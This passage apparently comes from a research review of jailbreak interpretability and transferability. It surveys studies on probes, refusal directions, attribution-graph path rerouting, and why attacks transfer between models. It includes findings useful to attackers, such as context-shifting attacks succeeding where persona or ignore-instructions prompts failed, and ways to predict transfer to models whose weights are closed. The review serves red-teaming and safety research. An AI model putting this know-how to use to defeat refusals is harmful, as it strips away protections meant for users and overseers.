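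Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. This would count against any single theory of jailbreaks and against defenses that rely on one warning sign. But a probe's accuracy also depends on the cutoff above which it predicts success. If a new attack raises all of the probe's scores, the probe can predict success for most of the attempts that failed and still rank the prompts correctly. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may have missed a feature that all the attacks share.

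The probes identified something that affects behavior. The researchers shifted the models' activations in the direction a probe associated with success or failure, then tested the models on 100 plain harmful requests. With non-linear probes, shifting the activations one way nearly doubled the share of harmful responses, and shifting them the other way reduced it. The researchers chose shifts that preserved the models' scores on a general knowledge test, so the reduction didn't come from damaging the models. Linear probes worked less well, which suggests that no single direction captures what makes attacks succeed.

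### One refusal direction and many attacks

Other researchers have found more in common between attacks. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in several open models depends on one direction in their activations, according to the summary in Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. Removing that direction made the models do things that safety training had suppressed, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, then removing it means replacing the activations h with

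h − (h·r) r

which leaves everything else about the activations unchanged.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026, first released in 2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery studied attacks rather than refusals. They took the average difference in activations between requests with and without a jailbreak, much as Chen and colleagues did for persona vectors. With a vector from one class of jailbreaks, they could make a model resist other classes, even when the prompts had little in common. They suggest that diverse attacks may exploit a common internal mechanism.

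These findings seem to conflict with those of Kirch and colleagues, but both could be right if attacks weaken refusal in different ways. A probe trained on some attacks could then fail to recognize others, while strengthening refusal could still make many kinds of attack less effective. If a jailbreak vector mostly represents a weaker tendency to refuse, it would be useful against many attacks, however they had weakened refusal.

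Ball and colleagues also found that their vectors formed groups that people would recognize, such as persona attacks, fictional settings and changes of style. A model represents what a text is about, so prompts about characters should resemble one another internally even if the character contributes nothing to an attack's success. The groups therefore don't confirm practitioners' categories. To show that a group shares a cause, researchers would have to change the feature its members have in common and see whether all of them weaken.

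### Tracing the path from prompt to response

An attribution graph offers a more detailed view than a single direction. Its nodes are features inside the model, and its links estimate how strongly one feature influences another. In July 2026, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared the graphs for 30 pairs of prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each pair consisted of a harmless prompt and an attack. They calculated the strength of a path through the graph by multiplying the strengths of its links, and measured "path rerouting" as

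|strength under attack − strength in the harmless prompt| ÷ strength in the harmless prompt

averaged over up to 20 of the strongest paths.

Rerouting correlated with attack success (r = 0.461, 95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72, p = 0.010). Three other measures, including the number of safety-related features the attack suppressed, showed no significant correlation. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful attacks route computation around a model's safety features instead of switching them off.

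The evidence for this is thin, because only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded. The correlation accounts for about 21 percent of the variation in outcomes (0.461²). The researchers also judged responses by their first ten tokens, and one response they counted as a success began by describing the model as responsible and ethical. They report that longer versions went on to technical content, but changing even one of the four success labels could have altered the correlation considerably.

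Wagle and colleagues tested the explanation by switching off the three features that had grown most in each successful attack. All four attacks still worked. This may mean that an attack's effect is spread over many features, as they suggest, or that the features they chose weren't the important ones.

All four successful attacks moved from a harmless subject to a harmful one through something the two had in common. None of the 16 prompts that relied on personas, special modes, orders to ignore instructions or hypothetical framing succeeded. Among the ten prompts that the researchers classified as changes of context, the correlation between rerouting and success was 0.865. These results give some support to red-teamers who favor distraction, though the model is from 2023 and had probably been trained against the better-known attacks.

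A further run with 500 pairs couldn't confirm the main result. The harmless prompt and the attack in each pair were about unrelated subjects, so their graphs shared almost no paths and the rerouting measure was zero every time, even for the 42 attacks that succeeded. The measure therefore works only when there is a harmless prompt closely related to the attack, which limits its use for predicting new attacks.

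### When an attack works on a second model

Another way to find out whether attacks share a cause is to test which other models they work on. An attack should work on more models if it exploits something they have in common than if it exploits an accident of one model's safety training.

Angell and colleagues tested 33 attack strategies on 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts. They drew ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They scored each response from 0 to 1 using the measure from Souly and colleagues. They defined an attack's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest.

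For nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1. This variation limits how well anyone can predict a single response. If a prompt succeeds 60 percent of the time, even someone who knows that rate can correctly predict only 60 percent of individual results. A theory may therefore be more useful for predicting how often an attack will work than whether the next attempt will succeed.

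To compare two models, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the most similar activations in each model, and calculated

similarity = (neighbor links found in both models) ÷ (neighbor links found in either model)

If two models share 60 of the 100 neighbors of each prompt, their similarity is 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43. The prompts are harmless, so the measure doesn't directly depend on how the models refuse.

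The researchers then asked how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first than a randomly chosen attack that failed. Prediction was never poor between very similar models, and it was also good between some dissimilar ones.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Models from the same developer probably have similar safety training as well as similar representations, and on this evidence alone, either could explain why the same attacks work on them.

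### Making one model more like another

An experiment with three pairs of models helps distinguish between these explanations. In each pair, Angell and colleagues trained one model, the student, to imitate a teacher model from a different family. They used the teacher's answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless, and added 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it wouldn't forget how to refuse.

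The training made the models more similar. With Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which corresponds to sharing about 59 of 100 neighbors instead of 44. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on the student also became more likely to work on the teacher. Nonsense suffixes optimized on the trained students transferred better than suffixes optimized on the original students.

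This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. A control in which the student imitated a third model would make it stronger still. If transfer to the original target rose just as much in that control, the extra training could be the cause rather than similarity to the target, perhaps because the training changed which attacks counted as strong on the student.

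Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a more basic problem in how models represent text, not merely because safety training fails to generalize. The experiment does count against a simple form of mismatched generalization, in which a model's weaknesses depend only on what its developer left out of the safety data. The students' weaknesses became more like their teachers' even though the students had learned nothing from the teachers' refusals.

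A more complex form of the theory is still possible. How far a refusal generalizes depends on which other requests the model represents as similar to the ones in its safety training. If two models both represent a disguised request as very different from the plain version, training on plain requests may not teach either model to refuse the disguised one. Mismatched generalization would then cause the gaps, and the models would have the same gaps because they share representations. The students may also have learned to start answers the way their teachers do, which matters a great deal if safety training is as shallow as Qi and colleagues found.

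The published version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), adds a comparison of attack types, in which persona attacks transferred far more often than ciphers. Angell and colleagues explain that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models.

This is useful to red-teamers, who often develop an attack on one model and try it on another. But mismatched generalization predicts much the same result, because the smallest of the 20 models may have been unable to read the ciphers. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by comparing transfer only between models that had decoded harmless messages in the same cipher. If cipher attacks still transferred poorly, reading ability couldn't be the reason. Persona attacks don't transfer to every model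 either, since AIM failed on Claude v1.3.

### Similar models with different coordinates

Even when an attack transfers, researchers can't assume that measurements of one model's internals apply to another. Suppose a network turns an input x into internal activations Ax and then into an output BAx, where A and B are matrices. A second network replaces A with QA and B with BQ⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q⁻¹ and Q cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input and any attack that works on one works on the other, even though their internal activations, Ax and QAx, can differ.

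Suppose an attacker adds a vector d directly to the activations. The output changes by Bd in the first network and by BQ⁻¹d in the second, and these changes may be completely different. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a simple case and confirms it on language models. Attacks built inside one model's activations jailbroke that model but failed to transfer to others. If Q is a rotation, Angell and colleagues' similarity measure would still rate the two networks as identical, because rotation doesn't change which prompts are neighbors.

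A probe or refusal direction found in an open model can't be applied directly to a commercial model, even if the same prompts succeed against both. Red-teamers without access to a model's weights must rely on the prompt's text and on how similar models responded to it.

Whether an attack transfers may depend partly on the request itself. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with whether nonsense suffixes transfer to new prompts and models. One of them concerns the model's activations for the prompt without the suffix. This fits the finding by Hughes and colleagues that the requests that took the most attempts on one model tended to take the most on others. It also gives an attacker a basis for prediction that doesn't depend on the style of the attack.
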